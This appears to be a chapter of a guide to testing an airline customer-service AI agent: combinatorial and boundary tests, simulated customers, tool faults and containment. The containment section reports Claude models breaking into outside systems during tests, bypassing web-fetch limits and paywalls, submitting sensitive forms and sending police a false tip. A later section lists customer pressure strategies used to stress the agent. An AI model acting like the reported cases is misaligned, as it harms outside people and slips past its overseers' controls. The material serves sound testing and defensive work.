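Each scenario describes one customer on one day. A tester can get many more from it by listing the facts that might matter and changing them. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a trip that hasn't begun, on flights that the airline is still operating. Four facts could affect the agent's answer, and each has three values:

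- Fare class: basic economy, economy or business
- Insurance: none, a policy that covers the reason, or a policy that doesn't cover it
- Time since booking: two hours, two days or three weeks
- Who asks: a regular, silver or gold member

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. If each needs ten runs, the airline has to pay for and grade 810 conversations to test one kind of request. Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every value of one fact appears at least once with every value of each other fact. Nine scenarios are enough:

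| | Fare class | Insurance | Time since booking | Who asks | Correct result |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic economy | None | 2 hours | Regular | Cancel |
| 2 | Basic economy | Covers reason | 2 days | Silver | Cancel |
| 3 | Basic economy | Doesn't cover reason | 3 weeks | Gold | Refuse |
| 4 | Economy | None | 2 days | Gold | Refuse |
| 5 | Economy | Covers reason | 3 weeks | Regular | Cancel |
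| 6 | Economy | Doesn't cover reason | 2 hours | Silver | Cancel |
| 7 | Business | None | 3 weeks | Silver | Cancel |
| 8 | Business | Covers reason | 2 hours | Gold | Cancel |
| 9 | Business | Doesn't cover reason | 2 days | Regular | Cancel |

Covering every pair of values for four facts, each with three possible values, takes at least nine scenarios. Four facts form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each scenario covers six of them, and 54 ÷ 6 = 9. The saving over testing every full combination grows quickly as the tester adds facts. Ten facts with three values each have 59,049 full combinations, but 15 scenarios are enough to cover every pair. Free programs can generate these sets of scenarios.

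The method relies on most failures depending on only one or two facts. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) provides some support from a NASA database system, where a single value triggered 67% of failures and combinations of no more than two values accounted for 93%. These were failures in conventional software, though, and a model's mistakes may depend on more facts or on details that no tester would think to list.

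The airline's table also tests refusals too narrowly. Only two of the nine scenarios call for a refusal, and in both the customer is a gold member. An agent that refuses gold members correctly but gives in to silver members will pass all nine. Refusals are scarce because they require three conditions: the fare isn't business class, no insurance covers the reason, and more than a day has passed. Of the 81 combinations, 24 meet all three, and pairwise testing doesn't specifically select for them. The tester should add at least two scenarios by hand, one refusing a regular member and one refusing a silver member.

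Scenario 8 has the opposite problem. Three grounds justify the cancellation, so an agent that fails to apply the business class rule would still pass. The other six cancellations are more informative because each has only one valid ground. Pairwise tables are a good way to choose a first set of scenarios, but a tester needs to check the correct result for each scenario before relying on the set.

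### Metamorphic tests

For some requests, it is hard to say in advance exactly what the agent should do. A customer with a free day in Chicago might ask which of several connections is best, and no single answer is right. Metamorphic testing can still check the agent in such cases. The tester makes a known change to the request and checks whether the result changes as it should, rather than comparing one result with a correct answer. For example, if the customer asks the same question in different words, the agent should search the same flights and apply the same rules.

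Changing a detail about the customer often should not change the agent's decision. The airline's policy gives gold members more free bags, but no special right to cancel. Two customers with identical uninsured economy bookings, one gold and one regular, must therefore get the same answer when they try to cancel after three weeks. The answer must also be the same whether the customer is polite or rude, writes in broken English, or first tells a long story about a wedding.

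In other cases the result should change in a particular direction. Adding a checked bag must never make a trip cheaper. If a customer can't cancel an economy booking after two days, waiting another week mustn't make it possible, unless something else has changed.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a failure that a test like this might have caught. A Vietnamese bank was trying out an agent that screened new customers for money laundering, but was not yet acting on its decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule for converting names to the Latin letters on the list had dropped the accents and other marks from Vietnamese names. A tester could have checked, without knowing who was on the list, that each name returned the same matches with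 and without its marks.

The tester must correctly specify how the outcomes of the two requests should relate, which is easy to get wrong under the airline's policy. For example, if two customers have the same delay, the one who asks for compensation may be entitled to a certificate, while the one who doesn't ask should get nothing. A tester who assumed that both should receive the same treatment would report a failure where the agent had followed its rules. The airline might still reconsider whether the rule is fair after seeing this example.

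Metamorphic tests also miss errors that affect both requests equally, so an agent that refuses every cancellation would pass. As with any test of an agent, the tester has to run each version of the request several times and compare how often the agent cancels. Even so, these tests take little work to write, and they are among the few ways to check for unequal treatment without a list of correct answers.

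### Generating scenarios from a structured rulebook

Generating scenarios automatically might avoid much of this work. Tuan and Sanyal tested whether a language model writes better scenarios when given an ontology, a structured description of a field's concepts, roles and rules. For each rule in the ontology, their proposed method generates at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule has a numerical limit, such as a duty to report payments above $10,000, the method also generates cases just above and just below the limit. It then adds attacks on each action the agent may take.

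The study compared four ways of asking a model for scenarios. The first prompt gave only the agent's role and industry. The second paired each of five customer personas with each of six scenario categories. The third supplied eight passages retrieved from the ontology. The fourth supplied the ontology with its structure intact, except for 30% of the regulatory rules, which the researchers held back as a check against circular results.

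Tuan and Sanyal applied all four methods to five settings: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. For each method and setting, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three separate suites of 30 scenarios, which made 60 suites and 1,800 scenarios. The researchers had compiled 25 requirements for each setting from laws and regulations, 125 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged which requirements the scenarios tested.

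| Method | Average share of requirements covered | Compared with the ontology method |
|---|---:|---|
| Structured ontology | 48.3% | |
| Retrieved passages | about 45% | No significant difference (corrected *p* = 1.0) |
| Plain prompt | about 41% | No significant difference (corrected *p* = 0.243) |
| Personas | 33.1% | Significantly lower (corrected *p* = 0.0006) |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. Making several comparisons increases the chance that luck alone will produce a small *p*-value, so the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons, here three. Only the advantage over personas remained statistically significant. The corrected value for the plain prompt was 0.243, which implies an uncorrected value of about 0.08, also above the usual threshold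 of 0.05.

The ontology therefore beat the weakest alternative, but the study gives little reason to think that the ontology's structure matters more than its content. Retrieved passages did about as well, and in Vietnamese banking they did better, covering 57% of the requirements against the ontology's 49%. The ontology did best in healthcare, with 59% against 31% for the plain prompt, but this is one result out of five and varied a good deal between suites. The ontology still beat personas when two other models wrote the scenarios, by 14.4 percentage points with Qwen 2.5 72B and 11.2 with Gemma 4 26B.

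A scenario can also cover a rule without detecting a fault in the agent's instructions. The researchers planted 25 faults in these instructions, such as a wrong threshold or a missing regulation. Each of the four methods produced scenarios that should have revealed between 55% and 64% of the faults, with no significant difference between methods. When the researchers ran the scenarios on the faulty agents, the ontology's scenarios detected 40% of the faults, the lowest share of the four, while the scenarios from retrieved passages detected 57%. The gap between the faults that the ontology's scenarios should have revealed and those they did reveal may be specific to Claude Sonnet 4, since the other two models did not show it.

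The ontology's scenarios also scored highest for how specific they were to the industry, at 4.77 out of 5, a statistically significant difference. But the other methods scored between 4.53 and 4.62, and the researchers had set one full point beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. All four methods covered between 88% and 91% of a list of attack types. The paper concludes that attacks appear when the prompt includes a request for them, whatever other information the model has.

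Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that the model may have favoured its own work, since it was both writer and judge, and that the same person designed both the ontology and the list of requirements. Holding back 30% of the rules therefore doesn't make the test fully independent. Both problems could have affected the ontology's score, and having outside experts check the list would help.

The airline's policy is only a few pages long, so testers can put the whole text in the prompt and ask for permitted, forbidden and borderline cases under every rule. They should then tick off the rules that the scenarios cover on a separate list. In the study, even the best method missed more than half of the requirements with 30 scenarios per suite, and nobody would have noticed without such a list. Personas covered the rules poorly, but they are still useful for varying how customers behave, which matters for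 an agent that has to cope with anger and confusion.

### Building the test airline

Scenarios need a test environment to run in. For the airline's agent, this is a copy of the booking system with invented customers, where the agent can cancel flights and issue certificates without affecting real customers. The copy should include some untidy records, such as two customers with the same name, a reservation with a misspelt passenger name, and a flight whose departure time has changed twice. An agent that has only worked with clean data may mishandle such records.

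Before each run, the software restores the database to the scenario's starting state. It also has to fix the date or recalculate the booking time. Otherwise, a booking "made 23 hours ago" will be 47 hours old the next day and no longer a valid test of the 24-hour rule. A controllable clock also lets the tester skip ahead three hours to see what happens when a customer returns from a meeting.

Stand-ins replace the tools that reach outside systems, such as those for payments, e-mail and flight searches. They should accept the same inputs as the real tools and return results and errors in the same format. If the real cancellation tool lets the agent cancel anything, the stand-in must too, or the test will hide the mistakes it should reveal. Good stand-ins can also fail on command, by timing out halfway through a search or by charging a card and then returning an error. The airline needs to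 compare them with the real tools regularly, because a supplier may change the format of its prices while the stand-in keeps returning the old one.

The test environment should use the real model. In unit tests, developers often replace the model with prepared answers, which makes the tests fast, free and repeatable. As Red Hat points out, such tests check the code around the model but not the model's decisions. They are good for finding a fault in the retry logic, but they cannot show whether the airline's agent will cancel the wrong flight.

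Runs must not affect one another. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a log of changes to files, left by earlier attempts. The airline could have the same problem with its agent's memory. If a customer wins a waiver in the first run and the agent saves a note about it, the agent may grant the waiver more readily in the second, and the tester would then be measuring the effect of the note. To prevent this, the software should clear the memory, files and caches along with the database, except in scenarios that test memory.

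Runs that share resources can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. If 50 runs share a server and it runs out of memory, 20 of them may fail at once. The usual calculations treat runs as independent, so these 20 failures would look like strong evidence of a fault in the agent, even though they have a single cause. The environment should record its own errors separately so that the tester can discard and repeat the affected runs.

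Environments and scenarios both need upkeep. Red Hat advises teams to review the expected results whenever they add tools, change prompts or switch models, and to make the agent's author responsible for this. If a team adds new tools every week, its fixed queries go out of date too quickly to be worth the effort, and Red Hat suggests waiting until the agent is more stable. This is reasonable for an early prototype, but an agent that already handles customers' money needs at least a few tests of its most important rules, however fast it is changing.

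### Simulated customers

Most conversations depend on what the customer says next, so a tester can't write out all the messages beforehand. Instead, the tester gives a simulated customer, such as Mia Li, a script that states her aim, the facts she knows, what she will accept and when she should give up. Testers can then run thousands of conversations overnight, but the results depend on how well a language model plays the customer.

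Simulated customers make mistakes. They may reveal everything in the first message, invent a reservation number, accept a flight the script tells them to refuse, or end the conversation too early. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations from the τ-bench family and found that the simulated customer made mistakes in nearly half of the airline conversations, although most did not change the outcome. The share was about one in six in their newer telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer uses tools to operate a simulated phone and bases its reports on what the phone shows. The airline could similarly give its simulated customer a mock inbox containing the booking confirmation, so that the customer looks up the reservation number instead of inventing one.

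Even a simulated customer that follows its script may not behave like a person. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using τ-bench's online shop. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated the agent's success with real people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

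*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people and 31 models played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style, and seldom showed the frustration or vagueness of real people, so agents succeeded more often with them. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic customers.

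A difference of 9 points is larger than the effect of many changes a team would want to test. The airline should therefore keep the same model and instructions for the simulated customer when it compares two versions of its agent. If it upgrades the agent and the simulated customer at once, it won't know which caused a change in the score. The two studies also disagree somewhat about the direction of the error, so the airline can't simply subtract a few points from its results.

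Testers can make simulated customers more realistic by comparing their conversations with live ones for length, spelling, missing information and how often the customer changes course, and then adjusting the scripts. One script might tell the customer to answer only the last of the agent's questions, as hurried people often do. For the most important scenarios, it is worth paying a few dozen people to play the customer, preferably people whose writing is as varied as that of the airline's passengers. A simulated customer is still adequate for many tests, such as whether the agent ever cancels without an explicit yes, because any run in which it does so reveals a fault.

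### Realism and containment

The more realistic a test is, the more damage it can do if something goes wrong. The simplest way to make a test realistic is to connect the agent to real systems, and several incidents in 2026 showed the risk of doing this.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left Claude connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some tests that had also been online, and Anthropic found the fourth case later. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as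 serious.

In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with Anthropic's general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

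Security tests invite aggressive behaviour, so it would be easy to dismiss these cases as irrelevant to a customer-service agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is harder to set aside because it concerns more ordinary work on the web. The company found that Claude had:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
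- submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone matching the description in the area. Anthropic judged that the cases had little real-world effect and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

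An agent can't tell from a web form whether a real person, such as a police officer, will read what it submits. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation may make matters worse, since it then has less reason to be careful. The network and the tools therefore have to prevent it from reaching real people and live systems. The airline's test environment should block all outside connections except those on a short list, and use passwords that don't work on the live system. Invented customers should have e-mail addresses that cannot belong to anyone. Before each batch of runs, a small program should try to reach an outside website and the live booking system, and stop the tests if either attempt succeeds.

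Testers should also watch for agents that try to get past the barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also reviewed transcripts of recent evaluations and found several badly configured test environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. The airline probably doesn't need a special classifier, but it should record every blocked connection and have somebody find out why the agent attempted it.

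Containment makes some tests less realistic. Testers can have a web-search agent search a saved collection of pages, but the collection will lack the newest pages and most of the odd ones, and the agent will run into links to pages that weren't saved. Models may also behave differently when their inputs suggest a test, so obvious signs of an artificial setting can make the results misleading. The airline's agent is easier to contain because it has only a few tools, and the airline can replace every one that reaches the outside world. Its testers can therefore put most of their effort into creating believable customers and records, and leave the few checks that need the live system until a small share of real customers is using the new version.

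## Testing an agent at the edges of its policy

Most customers are not close to a policy limit. Someone who booked an hour ago can cancel, someone who bought an uninsured economy ticket three months ago usually can't, and the airline's agent may get both right with only a vague understanding of the 24-hour rule. A customer who booked 25 hours ago and insists that it was "less than a day" is a better test. Testers of conventional software have long used boundary value analysis, which tries values just on either side of a limit. Testers of an agent must also choose what the customer says, because an agent that refuses a polite request may give in to a persistent one.

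### From one rule to a set of tests

A tester can work through any rule in six steps: find it, split it into cases, work out exactly what it forbids, set up bookings just inside and just outside the limit, have the customer apply pressure, and check the run. Quan and colleagues' method, AgenTest, automates these steps.

It looks for rules in the system prompt, in the descriptions of the tools, and in a language model's general knowledge of the business. The last source matters because some rules are so obvious that nobody writes them down. In one example, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a checked bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. The prompt told the agent to identify the customer, and the tool accepted any reservation number, but neither required the reservation to belong to that customer.

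A tester working by hand can ask, for each tool, what must be true of the reservation, the customer and the earlier conversation before the agent uses it. For the cancellation tool, the reservation must belong to the customer and must not already be cancelled. The airline should approve these unwritten rules before anyone counts a breach as a failure.

The written cancellation rule has four grounds, so it splits into four permitted cases, each with one valid ground and three invalid ones. To find the forbidden cases, the tester negates the whole condition:

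*not cancellable = something flown OR (booked over 24 hours ago AND not cancelled by the airline AND not business class AND (uninsured OR reason not covered))*

This gives three forbidden cases: the trip has begun; the first three grounds all fail and the customer has no insurance; or the first three grounds all fail and the insurance doesn't cover the reason. Testers can easily make mistakes here by negating one ground at a time. A tester who writes "booked three days ago, so the agent must refuse" has made a faulty test if the customer holds a business ticket.

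The next table has a booking on each side of every limit. Unless otherwise noted, the customer has an uninsured economy booking, made three days ago, on flights that the airline is still operating.

| Part of the rule | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Booked within 24 hours | Booked 23 hours 50 minutes ago: cancel | Booked 24 hours 10 minutes ago: refuse |
| Cancelled by the airline | The airline has cancelled the flight: cancel | The airline has delayed the flight by nine hours: refuse |
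| Business class | Business ticket: cancel | Economy ticket, held by a gold member who normally flies business: refuse |
| Insurance covers the reason | Insured, and the customer is ill: cancel | Insured, and the customer has a new work meeting: refuse |
| Nothing flown yet | Business ticket, first flight leaves in an hour: cancel | Business ticket, first flight has left: transfer to a human |

Some of the policy's limits are unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* lists 15 ambiguities in the airline's policy. For example, the policy doesn't specify whether exactly 24 hours counts as "within" 24 hours, or whether a "business flight" includes a ticket that the customer upgraded after booking. Seven of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks depended on one of these ambiguities, and three models passed 37% of their runs on those tasks, compared with 51% on the rest. The benchmark's maintainers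 later revised all seven tasks in a new version, τ³-bench, but didn't change the policy. As a result, two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite expected answers. The airline would do better to clarify the clause, because one added sentence would also settle every future test of it.

Pressure comes next. AgenTest has a library of 67 strategies for the simulated customer, which the researchers wrote by considering how a customer could vary the timing, wording and completeness of a request. Applied to cancellation, some of them might produce a customer who:

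- misses the 24-hour limit by ten minutes and says that she booked "today"
- says "yes, go ahead" before the agent has listed any details
- presents the cancellation as a reasonable need, such as attending a funeral
- claims that another employee has already approved it
- asks to cancel her brother's reservation along with her own
- keeps asking after the agent has transferred her to a human

Finally, the tester checks the messages and tool calls as well as the database. To confirm that the test was valid, the tester also has to check that the booking was outside the limit and that the customer asked to cancel. AgenTest fixes its criteria before each run, so nobody can adjust them afterwards to suit what the agent did.

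### How AgenTest performed

AgenTest writes each case as a specification with three parts. The format comes from behaviour-driven development, in which programmers describe requirements through examples. *Given* sets out the facts, *When* describes the event, and *Then* states what the agent must, may or must not do. For example, given an uninsured economy booking made 25 hours ago on a flight that is still operating, when the customer asks to cancel because her plans have changed, then the agent must not cancel the booking.

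Quan and colleagues applied the method to the three agents in τ²-bench, which work for the airline, an online shop and a phone company. AgenTest collected 483 candidate rules. It removed duplicates and rules whose violation could not be observed in any run, added some it had missed, and split the remaining 369 into 551 specifications.

The researchers judged 88% of the specifications correct. All of those from the tool descriptions were correct, compared with 91% of those from the system prompts and 81% of those from general knowledge. Of the 66 mistakes, 30 had no support in the source, 19 contradicted it, and 17 left out a condition. One specification with a missing condition allowed the airline's agent to compensate a gold member who had not complained. Because about one specification in eight was wrong, a team would need to review the whole list before using it, though that is still much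 less work than writing it.

AgenTest managed to set up tests for 504 of the specifications. It ran each three times, first with a cooperative customer and then twice with a strategy from the library, for 1,512 runs per model. The agents broke 89 specifications when they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 on Qwen-3.8-Flash. For the airline alone, the figures were 23 and 37 out of 166.

The researchers compared these results with those from three other ways of testing the same agents. One was τ²-bench's own 278 handwritten tasks, in which a run is scored mainly by the final state of the database. Barres and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure how well models perform, and found that models did much worse when they had to guide a customer through changing phone settings than when they controlled everything themselves.

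*IntellAgent* (2025) describes a system that generates tests from a written policy. The system arranges the rules in a graph, picks combinations of them, and invents a customer and a database for each combination. A language model then judges the conversation between the customer and the agent. IntellAgent can't give its simulated customers tools to use, so it tested only the airline and the shop.

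*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a procedural manual, which can be more than 50 pages long. A language model writes a task and a list of checks on the agent's tool calls, such as whether it looked for an item in stock before ordering it. Separately, the language model writes a formal model of what the manual allows. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for sequences of tool calls that the checks accept and the formal model rejects, or the reverse. Each disagreement points to an error in one of the two, which the language model tries to repair. MANTRA's checks are thorough and always give the same verdict on the same run. But its agents receive only one message, have no simulated customer to answer their questions, and are told not to ask for confirmation, so it can't test whether an agent waits for confirmation.

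| Method | Specifications broken, DeepSeek | Runs per broken specification | Specifications broken, Qwen | Runs per broken specification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench tasks | 5 | 55.6 | 8 | 34.8 |
| IntellAgent | 20 | 51.0 | 41 | 24.9 |
| MANTRA | 6 | 110.0 | 12 | 55.0 |
| AgenTest | 89 | 17.0 | 121 | 12.5 |

Counted without overlaps, the three other methods together exposed 26 broken specifications with DeepSeek and 49 with Qwen. AgenTest exposed 3.4 times as many with DeepSeek and 2.5 times as many with Qwen. It also generally exposed more in the same number of runs. In 278 runs, the size of τ²-bench's task set, AgenTest exposed on average 20.3 broken specifications with DeepSeek and 27.7 with Qwen, compared with 5 and 8 for τ²-bench. In 660 runs, it exposed 45.2 and 61.7, compared with 6 and 12 for MANTRA. IntellAgent was slightly ahead in tests of up to 44 runs with DeepSeek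 and 178 with Qwen.

### How far to trust the comparison

The measure suits AgenTest because it counts the different specifications that an agent breaks, and AgenTest aims each test at a different one. IntellAgent found confirmed violations in 93 of about 1,020 conversations with DeepSeek, or 9%, while AgenTest found them in 7.7% of its runs. But 70 of IntellAgent's 93 broke the same rule, which forbids the agent from stating information that neither the customer nor a tool has supplied. AgenTest's advantage is therefore the variety of failures it finds. The airline needs that variety to learn which of its rules are weak, but it can infer little from it about how often real customers will suffer.

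The manual review also favoured AgenTest. The researchers read all of its runs, but only those runs of the other methods that the methods' own graders had reported as failures. Any violation that τ²-bench's database check missed went uncounted, and there may have been many. About 60% of AgenTest's faulty runs could not be detected from the final state. In roughly 40% the database had not changed. In the others it had changed in a way that a correct run could also have produced, as when the agent cancels an eligible booking without waiting for the customer to confirm.

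AgenTest's grader uses code to check tool calls and data, and a language model to judge the conversation. The reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations it reported with DeepSeek, a precision of 82.6%. Precision was 46.5% for IntellAgent, 25.0% for τ²-bench and 5.7% for MANTRA. The lowest figures look worse than they are, because an agent can fail a benchmark task without breaking any rule, for instance by not finding the flight the customer wanted. AgenTest's grader was much less reliable with cooperative customers, where 19 of its 38 reports were right. A team would still need people to read the reported failures.

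The paper's most impressive result is the effect of putting pressure on the agent. With only cooperative customers, AgenTest exposed 6 broken specifications, against 89 for the full method. The full method had three times as many runs, so it is fairer to compare the share of runs with a violation, which was 1.2% with only cooperative customers and 7.7% with the full method. But a third of the full method's runs also used cooperative customers, and in the runs that used a pressure strategy, the rate was about 11%. Pressure therefore made a violation roughly nine times as likely, and a suite with only cooperative customers would have missed nearly all of the violations.

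Choosing the right strategy seems to matter far less. AgenTest records which strategies have exposed violations and favours those in later rounds. When the researchers chose strategies at random instead, they still found 84 broken specifications, and 6.9% of runs contained a violation. The difference from 7.7% is small enough to be chance. The airline could copy the list of strategies, pick from it at random, and probably find almost as many violations.

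AgenTest also missed many of the broken specifications that the other methods found, exposing only 6 of 26 with DeepSeek and 24 of 49 with Qwen. It had tested every one it missed, but the agent behaved correctly in those tests. Most of these failures came up in long conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation for an earlier one, whereas AgenTest tests one specification at a time. The small overlap suggests that all the methods missed many other violations. The airline should therefore combine some of its boundary cases, for example by having a customer change one booking and then ask to cancel another that is just outside the limit.

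AgenTest also misses wrongful refusals. When a rule permits an action, the specification allows the agent to take it but does not require it, so a refusal also passes. This is why the "just inside" column of the earlier table lists cancelling as the required action.

The study used two small models, and a stronger model would probably break fewer rules, or different ones. Agents on Qwen tried to follow a stated rule but got it wrong in 45 cases, compared with 17 on DeepSeek. About half of the broken specifications on DeepSeek, and over a third on Qwen, involved rules that neither the prompt nor the tools stated, so the remedy may be a better prompt rather than a better model. The specifications depend only on the prompt and the tools, so a team can rerun them whenever it changes the model.

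AgenTest requires access to the agent's prompt, tools and data, but an airline that buys its agent from a supplier may have only the chat window. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tester can still find many of the limits. The system holds about a dozen exploratory conversations with the agent and maps the steps the agent takes, such as asking for a reason or requesting confirmation. It then returns to each step and does something that may be hard for the agent to handle. On four agents from τ³-bench, its tests covered an average of 39 to 46 different boundaries per agent.

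In one test, a customer asked to cancel a business trip for two, gave a reason, and planned to change her mind in the next message. The airline's agent cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. In another test, the agent quoted $25 for a flight change and then charged $83. Reviewers confirmed only 43 of the 81 apparent faults found by boundary tests, so these results need checking by hand too. The method also can't detect a fault that never shows in the agent's replies, such as an unmentioned charge to the wrong card.

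### When the tools fail

Like pressure from customers, faulty tools can cause the agent to misjudge which side of the policy boundary a booking falls on. During a storm, the airline's flight search may time out, return half its results, or show that morning's departure times. If the flight status is out of date, the agent may refuse to cancel a trip that the airline cancelled an hour earlier.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates faults that an agent can read from faults that it has to infer. An error message is loud. A price that is 40% too high, in the usual format, is quiet. The airline's testers need both kinds, and have to decide in advance what the agent should do:

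| Fault | Example | Behaviour to require |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The cancellation tool doesn't answer, though the cancellation may have gone through | Look up the reservation before trying again, and don't tell the customer that it worked |
| Partial data | The booking arrives without its insurance details | Look again or transfer the customer, rather than assume there is no insurance |
| Stale data | The flight status carries a time stamp from six hours ago | Notice the time stamp and check again before refusing |
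| Empty result | The search finds no reservations for a customer who has two | Ask for a reservation number, rather than say that she has no bookings |

Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, measured the effect of such faults on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The agents used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In one experiment Gupta made between 15% and 20% of tool calls fail, using one type of fault at a time or a mixture:

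| Type of fault | Runs passed |
|---|---:|
| Timeouts | 98.75% |
| Partial responses | 97.5% |
| Mixture | 96.25% |
| Rate limits (the tool refuses because it has had too many requests) | 93.75% |

Gupta has only weak evidence for concluding that rate limits do the most harm. Each figure comes from 80 runs, and the best and worst results are 79 and 75 passes. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The finding that problems add up is more useful. One model passed about 97% of runs under ideal conditions and 84% when the tools failed and the customer also phrased requests unusually.

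These agents coped well partly because many of the faults were temporary and a second attempt often worked. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) used mostly permanent faults, and the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion. Some of the fall was unavoidable, because no agent can book a flight with a booking tool that never works. For permanent faults, the airline should judge the agent on whether it admits the problem and hands the customer over, not on whether it completes the booking.

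Agents handle tool faults worse when the fault gives no warning than when it is obvious. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded an agent's run with working tools, then replayed it with one tool response changed, so that any difference came from the fault. They tested five agents on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each. The agents passed 92% of the runs with timeouts, error messages, refused permissions or changed formats, but only 48% of those where the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without any warning. When asked for the current population of India, three of the five agents gave a figure from the 2011 census, although the tool's response included the year.

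With automatic retries, the weakest agent passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three, but it still passed only three or four of the ten with stale data, because retrying the tool returned the same old data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the quiet scenarios themselves and regard the finding as a hypothesis that needs more evidence.

A test with stale data is fair only if the response contains a clue, such as a time stamp. Without one, no agent could notice the problem, so the airline's engineers should add it. Testers also need to check that the fault really happened during the run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* removed or altered tools that each task was supposed to require, but in more than a quarter of those trials the agent never called the tool at the right moment and so never met the fault. Counting such runs as passes would overstate how well the agent handles faults.

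### Putting the rules into the tools

An experienced programmer might object to much of this effort. If the airline forbids certain cancellations, the cancellation tool should refuse them, and then it wouldn't matter how persuasive the customer was. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the mock airline leaves these checks to its agent, with two warnings in the policy. A real airline could build the checks into its tools.

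There is strong evidence for checking an agent's tool calls before they run. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a few simple checks before each call raised the airline agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn the written policy into such checks. Without them, 66.3% of the agent's changes to the airline's data broke a rule, or 36.8% if one yes from the customer could cover several changes. The checks lowered the figure to 2.6%.

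The checks also raised the success rate of an agent running on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 22.8% to 46.8%, but that gain partly reflects the choice of tasks. The agent made only 28 changes to the database in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no change. The right answer in this benchmark is often to do nothing, so checks that block nearly everything can score well.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expressed 45 rules for the airline, the shop and the phone company in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. It proved that its program, which refuses calls that break the rules, applies them exactly as written. Agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the program and none with it. The share of tasks that agents completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the program only refused calls. When the refusal also included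 the rule that the call had broken, the share was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from 72.7%.

Quan and colleagues agree that rules about ownership, permitted values and the order of steps should go into the tools. In their tests with cooperative customers, code handled 85% of the grader's checks, and the same code could have blocked the action in the first place. The airline should put its rules into the tools wherever it can, because a correct check there makes it impossible for an agent to break the 24-hour rule, while a test can only estimate how often that happens.

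The checks need testing too, though. Yu and colleagues found that the language model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in. They had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline because of such faults. Working rules can also be too strict. In a simulated workplace chat system, their checks stopped every attack but reduced success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because the agent often needed to contact people the user hadn't named. The airline can use its table of boundary cases to test that the tool refuses the cases in the "just outside" column and allows those in the "just inside" column.

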